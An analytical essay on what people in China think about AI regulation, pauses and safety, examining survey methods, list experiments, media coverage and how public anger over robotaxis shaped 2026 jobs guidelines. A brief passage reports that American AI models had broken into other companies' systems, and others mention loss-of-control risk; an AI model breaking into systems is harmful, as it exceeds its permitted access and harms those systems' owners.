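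China's first place is weaker evidence of public support for regulation than it seems. Respondents in China also gave higher ratings than people elsewhere to every kind of regulatory proposal, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to habits of answering surveys. When they adjusted for age, education, income and attitudes, China and the United States both scored about 0.3 points below Britain. Answers also varied less in China than in any other country, so few people there seem to have had very strong objections. People in China probably want regulation about as much as Americans do, although they are far more optimistic about AI.

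The second part of the study comes closer to asking what they would give up for it. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

- their purpose was either to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation
- either governments or technology firms would write the rules
- the rules would be either national or international

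Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was safety. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. It was weakest in China and India, and in China it was not statistically significant (p = 0.072, above the usual threshold of 0.05). The Chinese result was significant when Lundgren and Tallberg left out the weights that correct for imbalances in the sample, so people in China probably do have a slight preference for safety.

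This affects how to interpret the 5.59 score for regulation. In English-language debates, regulating AI usually means restraining it. But a person in China can agree that AI requires regulation and have in mind standards and state programmes that help Chinese companies grow. Xi's speech in Shanghai also combined the two aims. We therefore can't treat a high score for regulation as a measure of support for AI safety, even before considering what people would give up for it.

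The other two choices were clearer. Respondents in China preferred rules written by governments more strongly than people in any other country surveyed, and they preferred national rules to international ones. This is compatible with most of the students thinking AI wouldn't be safe without American cooperation, because someone can believe that both countries have to act and still want Beijing to write the rules for China. The study argues that policy in the major powers doesn't match what citizens want, but Chinese policy seems quite close to what Chinese respondents chose on who should make the rules and at what level.

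The study also offers evidence on whether the students were typical. Across the seven countries combined, people with high education, high income and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than people with none of these, by 8.5 points. That again suggests that polls of elite students understate the public's caution. But the national sample in China, which included many people without degrees, still showed only a weak preference for safety, which is evidence against this. Only a poll that puts the pause question to a national sample could show whether the students' views were typical.

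### Fear of AI and support for limits

In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China and the United States, for *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Respondents said how far they agreed that unchecked AI development could threaten humanity's existence, and that letting AI make more decisions risks a loss of control over people's lives. The study combines these answers with others about unemployment and voter manipulation into a single measure of perceived risk, which it uses to explain opinions on military AI. Its main results therefore don't rank the countries by fear of losing control.

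The one finding on human control in China concerns military AI. Of six military uses, people in every country, including China, were least willing to accept a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. They were more willing to accept AI that analyses satellite images or suggests evacuation routes. People in China therefore also object to machines that kill on their own, but this objection is much narrower than a general fear of losing control of AI.

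Across the nine countries together, Jungherr and colleagues found that people who see more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that some people think their own country can't do without dangerous technology. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as risky more strongly prefer regulation aimed at safety. The same person could well hold both views, wanting strict rules for chatbots and an army with better AI than its rivals.

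Western polls also show more support for rules than for stopping AI. In a survey of nine Western countries, half of Americans said AI already harms society, but Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes the public mood across those countries as a demand for rules, not bans.

American researchers have asked about much tougher limits. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a survey that asked respondents whether they supported government regulation that slows AI down, a ban on AI smarter than humans, and a worldwide ban on data centres large enough to train such AI. These statements don't mention downsides such as slower medical research or fewer new jobs. But agreeing with them means supporting limits that would really hold the industry back, while wanting a governance framework, as 90.8% did, does not.

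Such questions would no longer be unusual in China. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview in which Yi Zeng, who led the 2023 survey on the pause, told a People's Daily commentator that it was better to "slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster. If a commentator from a party newspaper can discuss slowing down with a scientist, a pollster could probably ask 2,000 ordinary people whether they agree with him, and whether they would still agree if American companies did not slow down.

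## Can survey answers from China be taken at face value?

People in China are almost certainly more hopeful about AI than Americans, but a single percentage from a Chinese poll could easily be ten points too high. Pollsters mostly reach people who are online, and some of those people may hide opinions that seem risky to share. Researchers have measured how many people hide their opinions when asked about the government, but nobody seems to have measured this for questions about AI.

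### Who gets asked

Foreign pollsters in China often recruit respondents through companies that reward people for completing online questionnaires. For one survey experiment, Kostka worked with the American market research company Qualtrics, which approached a pool of at least 5.6 million people in mainland China through eight partner companies. That is about one in 200 of the country's internet users. People who answer surveys for small rewards may also differ from those who don't.

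Quotas only partly correct the skew in online samples. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) describes a 2018 Qualtrics survey of 1,602 people, with quotas meant to make the sample resemble China's internet population. The sample was still younger and better educated, which Nicholson and Huang call typical of online surveys in China. The KPMG researchers gave a similar warning about their own samples.

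Pollsters try to repair such imbalances by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of a sample went to university, and that 80% of these graduates are optimistic about AI, compared with 60% of everyone else. The raw result is 72%. If graduates make up only 20% of the population, the weighted result is:

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 60% = 64%

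Weighting by education works only if the non-graduates in the sample think like those outside it. If just 50% of all non-graduates are optimistic, the correct figure is 56%, and weighting won't produce it. The categories can also be very broad. Nicholson and Huang weighted by gender, education, party membership and age, but used only two age groups, below and above 30, so a 35-year-old could stand in for a 70-year-old.

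Weighting can't add people who never go online. China has 1.125 billion internet users and about 1.4 billion people, so roughly one person in five is offline, including many small children. But this can't explain all of the difference from the United States. If KPMG's 69% is right for internet users and no one offline agrees that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, the national figure would still be 0.8 × 69% = 55%, well above the American 35%.

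### Permission to ask

Chinese law affects which questions pollsters ask. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Investigation* (2004) forbid foreign organisations to survey people in China directly, so they have to hire a licensed Chinese institution. Market research, which covers goods and commercial services, needs no further permission. For a "social investigation", the institution must first get the authorities' approval for the questionnaire.

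A question about the drawbacks of AI products might pass as market research, but one about pausing AI development probably wouldn't. This may be one reason foreign polls often ask people in China about AI products but rarely about limits on AI.

Officials said at the time that the rules protected state secrets and social stability, among other things, according to *Statistics Bureau Explains Regulation of Surveys Involving Foreigners* (2004), a notice from CECC, a US congressional commission on China. The maximum fine for breaking them was 30,000 yuan. The *Regulations for the Implementation of the Statistics Law* (2017) raised it to 2 million yuan, or up to three times the illegal income if that income is 500,000 yuan or more.

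The first page of an approved social survey must also show the approving authority and the approval number. Respondents can then see that the survey is legal, but they also learn that a government office has seen the questions, and some may wonder whether it will see their answers.

Survey companies also add their own rules. Prodege (2023), which runs a survey panel, bars its clients from asking Chinese respondents about government policies, accidents, or disputes over labour or public opinion. A client could presumably ask people how often they use a chatbot, but not whether the government regulates chatbots well. Other companies must be less strict, since Lundgren and Tallberg asked about regulating AI.

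Some pollsters avoid the approval process by telephoning from abroad. Volos (2025) explains in *What Chinese Citizens Really Think About Their Country's Global Role* that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, did this because the official route was "prohibitively complex". Its interviewers spoke Mandarin and had training in regional dialects. Volos says the sample represented the whole country, but adds that people interested in public affairs may have been more willing to take part. He also believes the national pride respondents expressed was genuine. That may be so, but people may also be reluctant to criticise their government during an unexpected call from abroad.

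### How a list experiment works

Preference falsification means misstating one's views, in public or to a pollster, because the true ones seem risky or unwelcome. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term to explain how the Soviet Union could collapse so quickly. If many people oppose a government but say they support it, polls will show strong support until shortly before it falls.

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without asking anyone to admit to it:

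1. Researchers divide the respondents into two groups at random.
2. The control group reads a list of harmless statements. Each person reports how many he or she agrees with, but not which ones.
3. The second group reads the same list with one sensitive statement added, and also reports only a number.
4. The researchers subtract the control group's average from the second group's.

Suppose the control group agrees with 2.0 statements on average, and the group that also sees the sensitive statement agrees with 2.3. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should agree with about the same number of harmless statements. The extra 0.3 must come from the sensitive statement, so about 30% of people agree with it.

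The secrecy fails if someone agrees with everything on the list, because the highest possible number reveals their answer. Researchers therefore choose lists that few people will accept or reject in full. Nicholson and Huang asked respondents how many of the following they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police. The second group's list also included the central government.

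The method is also imprecise because the harmless statements add noise. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. Asking the same 2,000 people directly would give a margin of about two points.

### How much people overstate support for the government

The main list experiments in China differ widely in their results:

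| Statement | Survey | Asked directly | List experiment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the central government | 2012–13 | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Trust in the central government | 2018 | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Trust in local government | 2018 | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 |
| Removing the presidential term limit | 2018 | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 |
| Support for Xi Jinping's leadership | 2020 | About 94% | 65–70% | 24–29 |
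| China's system of government is best | 2020 | 85–89% | Just over 50% | About 35 |

The political scientist Wenfang Tang ran the earliest of these in a nationally representative, face-to-face survey. The three results from 2018 come from Nicholson and Huang, whose survey began in April, a month after China removed the limit on presidential terms. The direct figure for the question about term limits excludes people who gave a neutral answer.

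*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018), an online study with four list experiments, found that people overstated their support for the regime by 16 to 22 percentage points. According to Nicholson and Huang, the version published in 2019 gives a gap of 25 points for confidence in the central government. Self-censorship was most common among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Online panels tend to overrepresent all of these groups except women, so the gap for the whole country could be smaller.

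The 2020 figures come from researchers at the University of Southern California, who tried to avoid this problem. They surveyed about 2,000 people in June and another 2,000 in November, with quotas for age, gender, income and province based on the 2010 census. Their average gap, reported as 28.5 points in one place and 25.5 in another, is about twice the 14 points that Blair, Coppock and Moor found by combining 21 studies of authoritarian countries. The researchers think real support may be lower still, because respondents who fear online surveillance may not trust a list experiment either.

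Carelessness could push the numbers in the same direction as fear. Someone who picks a number at random from zero to three will average 1.5, and someone who picks from zero to four will average 2.0. The difference looks like 50% agreement with the sensitive statement. If 94% of people really supported Xi and a fifth of respondents answered at random, the list experiment would show:

0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 50% = 85%

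That creates a gap of nine points without anyone lying. Hickel's *Support for government in China* cites research finding that such errors may be larger than the misreporting the method is meant to correct. But carelessness probably can't explain the whole 2020 result. About 60% of respondents would have had to answer at random to bring 94% down to 67%, and the gap remained when the California team left out people who seemed inattentive.

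### Evidence that most people are sincere

The four-point gap Tang found is the best-known evidence that people mostly tell pollsters the truth. The California researchers object that some of his harmless statements were easy to check, such as attending a sports match every week. Interviewers in face-to-face surveys have also seen respondents count the items on their fingers, which can reveal the answers the method is meant to hide. The timing also matters, since people may have become more cautious between 2012 and 2020.

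Refusals are a different kind of evidence, because people who are afraid of a question can skip it. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) found that in many authoritarian countries, people skip questions about the government no more often than people in democracies do. That makes it less likely that many of them pretend to like governments they despise. China is an exception, and one of the study's authors estimates that roughly 10% of people there aren't comfortable revealing their views of the government in surveys.

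Huang, Intawan and Nicholson's *In Government We Trust* used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect a word such as "government" with good or bad words. It found that the Chinese public instinctively trusts the government. Hickel takes this as a sign that the high trust in ordinary polls isn't due to fear. But the study also found that instinctive trust was unrelated to the trust people stated, so the test can't confirm that those who said they trusted the government meant it. The California team adds that someone who has learned to be careful might connect "government" with good words out of habit.

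CSIS's *Public Opinion in China* describes survey data in which people in China hold diverse views on policy and don't always support the government's choices. Even in the list experiments, a majority trusted the central government. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that support is real but that surveys overstate it, and they seem to overstate it most on questions about the top leadership or the political system.

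### Is it risky to doubt AI?

Doubting AI is probably much safer than doubting Xi. Even if people overstated their optimism about AI as much as their support for the government in the 2020 surveys, KPMG's result would be:

69% − 28.5% = 40.5%

That would still be slightly above the American 35%. A deduction that large is hard to justify, because asking whether AI does more good than harm doesn't test loyalty. The state promotes AI, but Xi has also called for measures against loss of control, so someone who wants to please the authorities could express either hope about the technology or concern about its risks.

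In the S&P Global poll, about as many people in China as in the United States said they feared for their jobs, so this fear seems fairly easy to admit. If some people in China hid it, the fear would be more common there than in the United States. It is probably riskier to say that the government has failed to protect workers, since that criticizes policy, the kind of subject Prodege excludes.

State surveillance is the most sensitive of these subjects. The elite students whom Corvino and Li polled ranked surveillance and loss of privacy first among AI's dangers, even though they had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid. Perhaps they weren't very afraid, or perhaps they were thinking of companies, since the question didn't specify who was watching. They might have ranked the dangers differently if asked about police cameras.

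Corvino and Li consider most of their questions apolitical, except those on government regulation and cooperation with the United States. The answers on both topics matched what the government wants, so support for regulation may be overstated. Support for a pause may instead be understated. In 2023 and 2024, Chinese respondents could support one without contradicting a well-known official position, but since September 2026 they would be siding with an American proposal that the foreign ministry has publicly rejected.

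People may give a more acceptable answer to make a good impression as well as out of fear. Nicholson and Huang found that people who adjust their behaviour to impress others overstated their trust in the central government more than other people did. An office worker surrounded by keen users of AI might likewise exaggerate her enthusiasm for it to avoid seeming old-fashioned.

Such errors can also distort comparisons between groups. Lü and Yang, who study political trust in China, warn that it is hard to know in advance whether the errors will make a relationship look too strong or too weak. For example, if educated people hide their doubts about AI more than others do, education will seem to increase optimism more than it really does.

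No list experiment on AI attitudes in China appears to exist. A useful one would test two statements separately, perhaps "AI could escape human control" and "the government is promoting AI too quickly". Dai (2014) found in a list experiment in Beijing that people censor themselves more on some issues than on others, so respondents might hide their views on the second statement even if they didn't on the first. About 5,000 respondents per statement would reduce the margin of error to five points.

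### Agreeing, rating and translating

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. This agreement bias can raise both the share who say AI is beneficial and the share who say it frightens them. Pollsters can check for it by giving half the respondents the opposite statement, such as "AI will do more harm than good".

Most students in Corvino and Li's survey accepted the statement about AI's benefits but rejected the ones about a threat to humanity and about safety without American cooperation, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything. People with less education or less interest in AI might be more inclined to do so.

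People in different countries also use rating scales differently. If respondents in China tend to choose a six where equally convinced Britons choose a five, the Chinese respondents will seem to want more regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg suspected a similar effect in their survey. Researchers can reduce the problem by making people choose between two proposals, or by comparing rankings within each country, since someone who adds a point to every answer still ranks the same threat first.

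Translation is harder to check from published results. Pew Research Center tries to make its questions comparable in meaning and not just word for word, but good translators can still disagree. "Nervous" could be translated as *jinzhang* (紧张), which suggests the tension before an exam, or *danxin* (担心), which is closer to "worried". A person who uses chatbots every day may not feel tense about them but still worry about where AI is heading. For "excited", *xingfen* (兴奋) is stronger than *qidai* (期待), "looking forward to", so more people would probably agree with a statement that used *qidai*.

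Corvino and Li couldn't translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used "frontier AI" (*qianyan rengong zhineng*, 前沿人工智能), a more common phrase that they considered similar. But the Chinese phrase suggests AI at the leading edge of research, and a student could be keen on that without wanting AI to transform society.

Pollsters could test how a questionnaire's language affects answers in Singapore, where many people read both English and Chinese, by randomly giving each person one of the two versions. If the people who got the Chinese version were ten points more excited about AI, part of the difference between Chinese and American polls would probably come from the wording.

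## What does favourable coverage show about public support?

Favourable coverage of AI safety is very weak evidence that people in China support limits on AI. It is better evidence that people in technology and policy circles know the arguments, and some of them help shape the rules. But the clearest recent official request to slow anything down, in the October 2026 guidelines on AI and jobs, seems to have been prompted more by public anger about robotaxis and a weak job market than by essays about superintelligence.

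### From an article to a public that accepts the cost

Anyone who treats a sympathetic article as a sign of public support has to assume six things:

1. An editor published it because readers care about the risk.
2. Many people opened it.
3. The people who read it agreed.
4. Those readers resemble the rest of the public.
5. They favour a particular measure against the risk.
6. They still favour it when they know what it would cost.

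The evidence is strongest for the first items on this list, and there is none for the last. Editors certainly publish sympathetic pieces, but those pieces favour very different views. On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post that went viral. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Huxiu, the technology site 36Kr and the state-owned business outlet Yicai all covered the post sympathetically. Chinese tech and business media have therefore given favourable coverage both to Amodei's warnings and to one of his harshest critics, probably because their editors thought both made good stories.

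Even the most popular essays probably reached less than 0.1% of internet users, so audience size alone doesn't show that their readers represent the public.

It is much harder to tell whether those readers agreed. Users on Zhihu disagreed about "AI 2027", and nobody seems to have surveyed people before and after they read one of the essays. Zhang found overwhelming support for Liu in the comments on his post and on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu. Some users dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmist. But people who comment on a DeepSeek researcher's blog are likely to be fans of DeepSeek, so this isn't a fair sample of Amodei's readers either.

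Readers of technology news also differ from the general public, though it isn't clear whether they are more or less cautious about AI. They know more about the risks, but many earn their living from AI, and those who do were less supportive of a pause in the 2023 poll. A survey of AI Era's readers could therefore make the public seem less cautious than it is.

Liu's post also shows that someone can share the fear without acting on it. He optimises kernels, the low-level code that makes AI models run fast on chips, and expects AI to be as good at this as he is within a year. He also fears a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves. But he writes that if he stopped working, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway, so he has joined the "cruel arms race". A pollster would probably count Liu as worried about AI. He might accept a limit that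 bound every company in the world, but he doesn't say so in the post.

There is hardly any evidence about what people in China would give up for AI safety. The closest evidence is Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, in which people in China at most slightly preferred rules aimed at safety over rules aimed at innovation. No Chinese poll seems to have asked a national sample whether they would accept slower growth or delays to new services in return for a limit on the most advanced AI.

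These gaps don't mean that people oppose limits. A cook in Chengdu who has never heard of Amodei may want very strict ones because a swindler cloned her son's voice. But we can't tell from articles about Amodei's essay how many people like her there are.

### How little an article changes the odds

A simple calculation shows how weak the evidence is. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the Chinese public does or doesn't back strict limits on advanced AI. If the public backs them, sympathetic tech coverage is 90% likely. If it doesn't, such coverage is still 80% likely, because editors have other reasons to publish it. After seeing the coverage, this person should think the probability of public support is:

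(0.5 × 90%) ÷ (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80%) = 53%

The result depends on how much the two likelihoods differ, so the high figure of 90% doesn't help by itself. If the coverage were only 60% likely without public support, the probability of public support would rise to 60%.

Events in September suggest that favourable coverage is about as likely without public support as with it. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that much of the reporting on the slowdown in China's tech and business media was fairly factual. It covered what American executives had said and described the different camps. Yet the tech and policy community was mostly sceptical, with some doubting Amodei's motives and others doubting that a slowdown was feasible. So calm, serious coverage can appear even when many of the people closest to the subject are unconvinced.

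The calculation can't be repeated for every article, because the articles aren't independent. They are about the same American essay, and some are reprints or copy each other's errors. Once AI Era had published its summary of "AI 2027", more articles were likely to follow, regardless of what the public thought. Treating twenty articles as independent would wrongly multiply the odds by 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125, for each one. That would multiply the odds by about 10.5 in total and raise the probability from 50% to 91%.

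Other kinds of evidence would change the odds much more. The table again starts from 50% and uses invented likelihoods:

| Evidence | Likelihood if the public backs strict limits | Likelihood if it doesn't | New probability of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic tech coverage | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| A national poll that names the cost finds a majority for limits | 70% | 15% | 82% |
| The same poll finds no majority | 30% | 85% | 26% |
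| A large public campaign for limits without official backing | 20% | 2% | 91% |
| No such campaign | 80% | 98% | 45% |

The poll is useful because its result depends mainly on what people think. The likelihoods allow for error, since respondents may hide their views or misunderstand the question.

A public campaign would be even stronger evidence, because people would be taking a risk by joining it. But the absence of one is very weak evidence against public support, because Chinese censors remove posts that could lead to collective action. There would probably be no campaign even if most people wanted strict limits. Concluding that nobody in China wants them would be almost the same mistake as concluding from AI Era's articles that everybody does.

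### Can news change what people think?

Coverage that doesn't reflect public opinion might still influence it. The evidence from China links news to attitudes, but none of it concerns essays on AI risk.

In November 2017, researchers surveyed 738 people in mainland China online about AI and how often they followed it in different media. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated AI's benefits 3.90 on average and its risks 3.22. People who followed AI on television or WeChat tended to see more benefits, while those who followed it in newspapers tended to see fewer. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and several attitudes, such as deference to scientists. How often people followed AI in any medium was not associated with how much risk they saw.

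WeChat and television users were also more supportive of AI policies, and newspaper readers were less supportive. This doesn't show that WeChat articles create support for safety rules, because the questions covered policies to "guide" AI development as well as regulation and an international treaty. Someone who wanted the government to help AI companies grow could agree with several of these proposals.

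The survey also can't show whether media use shaped people's views, because people who already like AI may watch more television reports about it. Media use explained only 3.7% of the differences in how people rated AI's benefits and 6.4% of the differences in their support for policies. The survey also predates ChatGPT by five years, when few respondents could have read a long article about losing control of advanced AI.

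An experiment can get around the problem of cause and effect. In its 2025 survey, the Center for International Security and Strategy gave three groups of respondents news about trade between China and the United States and gave a fourth group nothing to read. Everyone then rated the United States from 0 to 100:

| What people read | Average rating of the United States |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.67 |
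| Positive news | 48.05 |
| Neutral news | 49.82 |
| Negative news | 35.27 |

Positive news raised the rating by 7.38 points, and negative news lowered it by 5.40, so the tone of a short text can change what people say about even a familiar country. However, neutral news raised it slightly more than positive news did. If each group had about 500 people and the ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

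Another result is harder to explain by tone. Among people who read nothing, 57% were unwilling to study, work or live in the United States, a higher share than in any other group. Even people who had read negative news were more willing to go, though they rated the country lower. Perhaps any news about trade made readers think of opportunities there. Whatever the reason, a favourable text doesn't simply make every related attitude more favourable.

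Participants also gave their ratings straight after reading, so the effect may have disappeared within days. Views of AI might be easier to influence than views of the United States, because many people haven't thought much about AI's long-term risks. But a summary of Amodei's essay could make readers more afraid without making them want a pause.

The same method would work for AI. Researchers could give each of 2,000 people AI Era's summary of an essay, a hostile article like Huxiu's, a neutral report or nothing. They would then ask whether people supported independent tests for the most powerful models even if the tests delayed new services by months, and ask again a month later. If the people given AI Era's summary were more supportive than the others the second time, its articles would affect public support as well as awareness.

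### Informed experts or curious readers?

Duff draws a hopeful conclusion from the warm reception of the four essays, though it is narrower than a claim of mass support. Contributors to AI Era and Synced might warn policymakers and engineers that very advanced AI could arrive soon and be hard to control. Duff thinks awareness of these risks makes Chinese developers less likely to build such systems without understanding the danger. It could also save time when Chinese and foreign experts meet, because neither side would have to start by explaining the basic risks.

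Some influential members of China's AI policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly concerned about the most advanced AI and interested in slowing down as one possible response. Their concern may have come from the summer's break-ins or from foreign colleagues rather than from Chinese articles. But they clearly knew the arguments, which is some evidence for Duff's view.

People can know the arguments without accepting all of them. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the blogger jacquesthibs suggests that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in AI that matches human abilities, but not in AI that far exceeds them. Someone with that view could read "AI 2027" with great interest and still think its ending was fantasy.

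A less hopeful explanation is that Chinese readers are curious about American labs and that dramatic headlines attract readers. This fits much of the coverage, including AI Era's doomsday headline and the articles prompted by Aschenbrenner's hedge fund. People can enjoy such articles without wanting the government to limit AI. An investor might even read a warning about superintelligence as a reason to buy shares in chipmakers.

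Amodei's two essays of 2026 allow a rough test. In both, he described the Chinese Communist Party as a danger and called for controls on chip exports. The January essay got a warm reception in Chinese tech media. In September he also asked developers to slow down, and the reception was much cooler. State media led the criticism. In the Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who said that Americans for and against a slowdown shared the aim of containing China.

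This is roughly what one would expect if many readers were interested in the warnings but unwilling to accept the sacrifices a remedy would require. But it isn't a clean test, because by September American models had broken into other companies' systems, and the foreign ministry condemned the essay within two days. Sheehan and Zhuang also point out that when a policy proposal comes with an attack on the party, the party will respond to the attack. A Chinese scientist's call for the same slowdown, without the passages about China, would be a much better test of what people think of slowing down.

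Both explanations can be right, because they may describe different readers. An engineer at Zhipu might take the September essay to a meeting on safety tests, while an investor might read it to guess what Anthropic will do next. Duff's explanation seems plausible for a few thousand specialists. For most other readers, curiosity is probably enough to explain the views.

### Who influences the rules?

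The engineer's opinion could matter more than the share of people who hold it suggests. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) compares policymaking to a funnel with four layers. First, a change in the real world, such as the release of ChatGPT, creates a problem. Xi's views and party ideology then determine how the problem is defined and which answers are acceptable. In the third layer, which Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", scholars, AI scientists, journalists and company lobbyists debate solutions. Finally, party and state bodies turn some of these into rules. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers. Duff's route from a WeChat article to a regulation runs through the third layer.

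Experts can influence China's AI rules, but they have also used that influence to weaken them. In April 2023 the internet regulator published a draft that required the training data and output of generative AI to be true and accurate, which was practically impossible for chatbots. Scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that the final version in July reflected many of the experts' suggestions and was easier to comply with. An expert who has read "AI 2027" may therefore have influence but use it to argue for fewer restrictions.

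Lee (2026) writes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that experts who worry about losing control of AI seem to have much less authority than the security agencies, which focus on political control, and the economic ministries, which want companies to adopt AI quickly. Chinese developers also have a reason to put this risk aside, because politically sensitive output can be a more immediate threat to their business.

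The experts may still be gaining influence over official language. On November 16, 2026, Qiushi warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. As jacquesthibs reports, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Four days later, President Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. But the Qiushi article didn't call for a slowdown, and nothing suggests that the public had asked for the warning.

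Public anger has had a clearer effect on rules about everyday harms. Academics and journalists documented how algorithms pushed food delivery workers into dangerous conditions, and after a public outcry the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms included protections for these workers. Face-swapping videos also caught the public's attention, which led regulators to consider the threat of deepfakes, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Their rules on "deep synthesis" followed in 2022. Tencent had popularised that term as a more harmless-sounding name for the technology, so a company also helped to shape the result.

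### Jobs as a test case

The October 2026 guidelines from the General Office of the State Council are a good test of what influences policy, because they call for caution about using AI. Job loss is one of the AI risks in the regulators' own framework. Under the guidelines, local governments are to be prudent about the scope, intensity and pace of AI use in labour-intensive industries and to disrupt workers as little as possible. The guidelines also give priority to AI in dangerous jobs and jobs with labour shortages. Officials reviewing certain projects that could seriously affect employment are to assess the risk to jobs at the same time.

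The guidelines only encourage companies to try out an "unemployment buffer period", in which they would warn workers before introducing AI on a large scale and help them move to other jobs.

Official documents had mentioned AI's risks to employment before, but Farquharson notes that such an unequivocal call to slow adoption was new. The call is limited, because the guidelines also promote AI in farming, industry and services and tell schools and universities to expand AI courses at exceptional speed. They don't replace the AI+ plan, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025).

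Public anger probably helped produce this caution. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* traces the change in official thinking to Wuhan, where Baidu was introducing robotaxis in 2024. In late June, a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. A couple of weeks later, after a robotaxi hit a pedestrian, the argument about drivers' livelihoods became a top trending topic. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by ordering robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute, though he could find no record of this.

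Several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told Sheehan that the outcry had made officials take job losses more seriously. His small surveys fit that account. In early 2024, before the outcry, about a dozen policy specialists ranked the effect on jobs sixth among seven AI risks. In early 2026, a similar group ranked it second, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls the surveys very unscientific, and the specialists may not have said what they really thought.

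Wuhan can't have been the only cause. Young people were struggling to find work, many employees had seen their pay cut, and economists were pressing for action. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai responded to growing public concern by recommending a better welfare system and changes to household registration, which ties many public services to a person's official home. Angry drivers and experts like Cai pushed in the same direction, so it is impossible to say how much influence each had. But a large group of people could already see a threat to their own income, which gave warnings about jobs a constituency that warnings about superintelligence lacked.

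Newspaper coverage would have been a poor guide to public worry about AI. In March 2026 a People's Daily commentary argued that AI was not taking people's jobs, and Science and Technology Daily told online platforms to stop spreading the fear of being left behind. The newspapers were probably so reassuring because people were worried, so someone who judged the public mood by this favourable coverage might have wrongly concluded that people were calm.

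The guidelines show that the government considered unemployment serious enough to ask for caution, but they don't prove that most people want AI to slow down. A taxi driver may want fewer robotaxis in Wuhan and have no objection to more powerful chatbots. The clause on labour-intensive industries also doesn't directly affect the training of advanced models, which needs many chips but relatively few workers, so a company could follow the clause fully and still try to build superintelligence.

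The guidelines will also make later coverage harder to interpret. According to Xinhua's summary, they tell officials to strengthen "publicity and guidance" and create a social atmosphere that favours employment and new businesses. If Chinese newspapers print twice as many articles next year about companies that protect their workers from AI, some editors will be responding to readers who fear for their jobs, and others will be following the guidelines.
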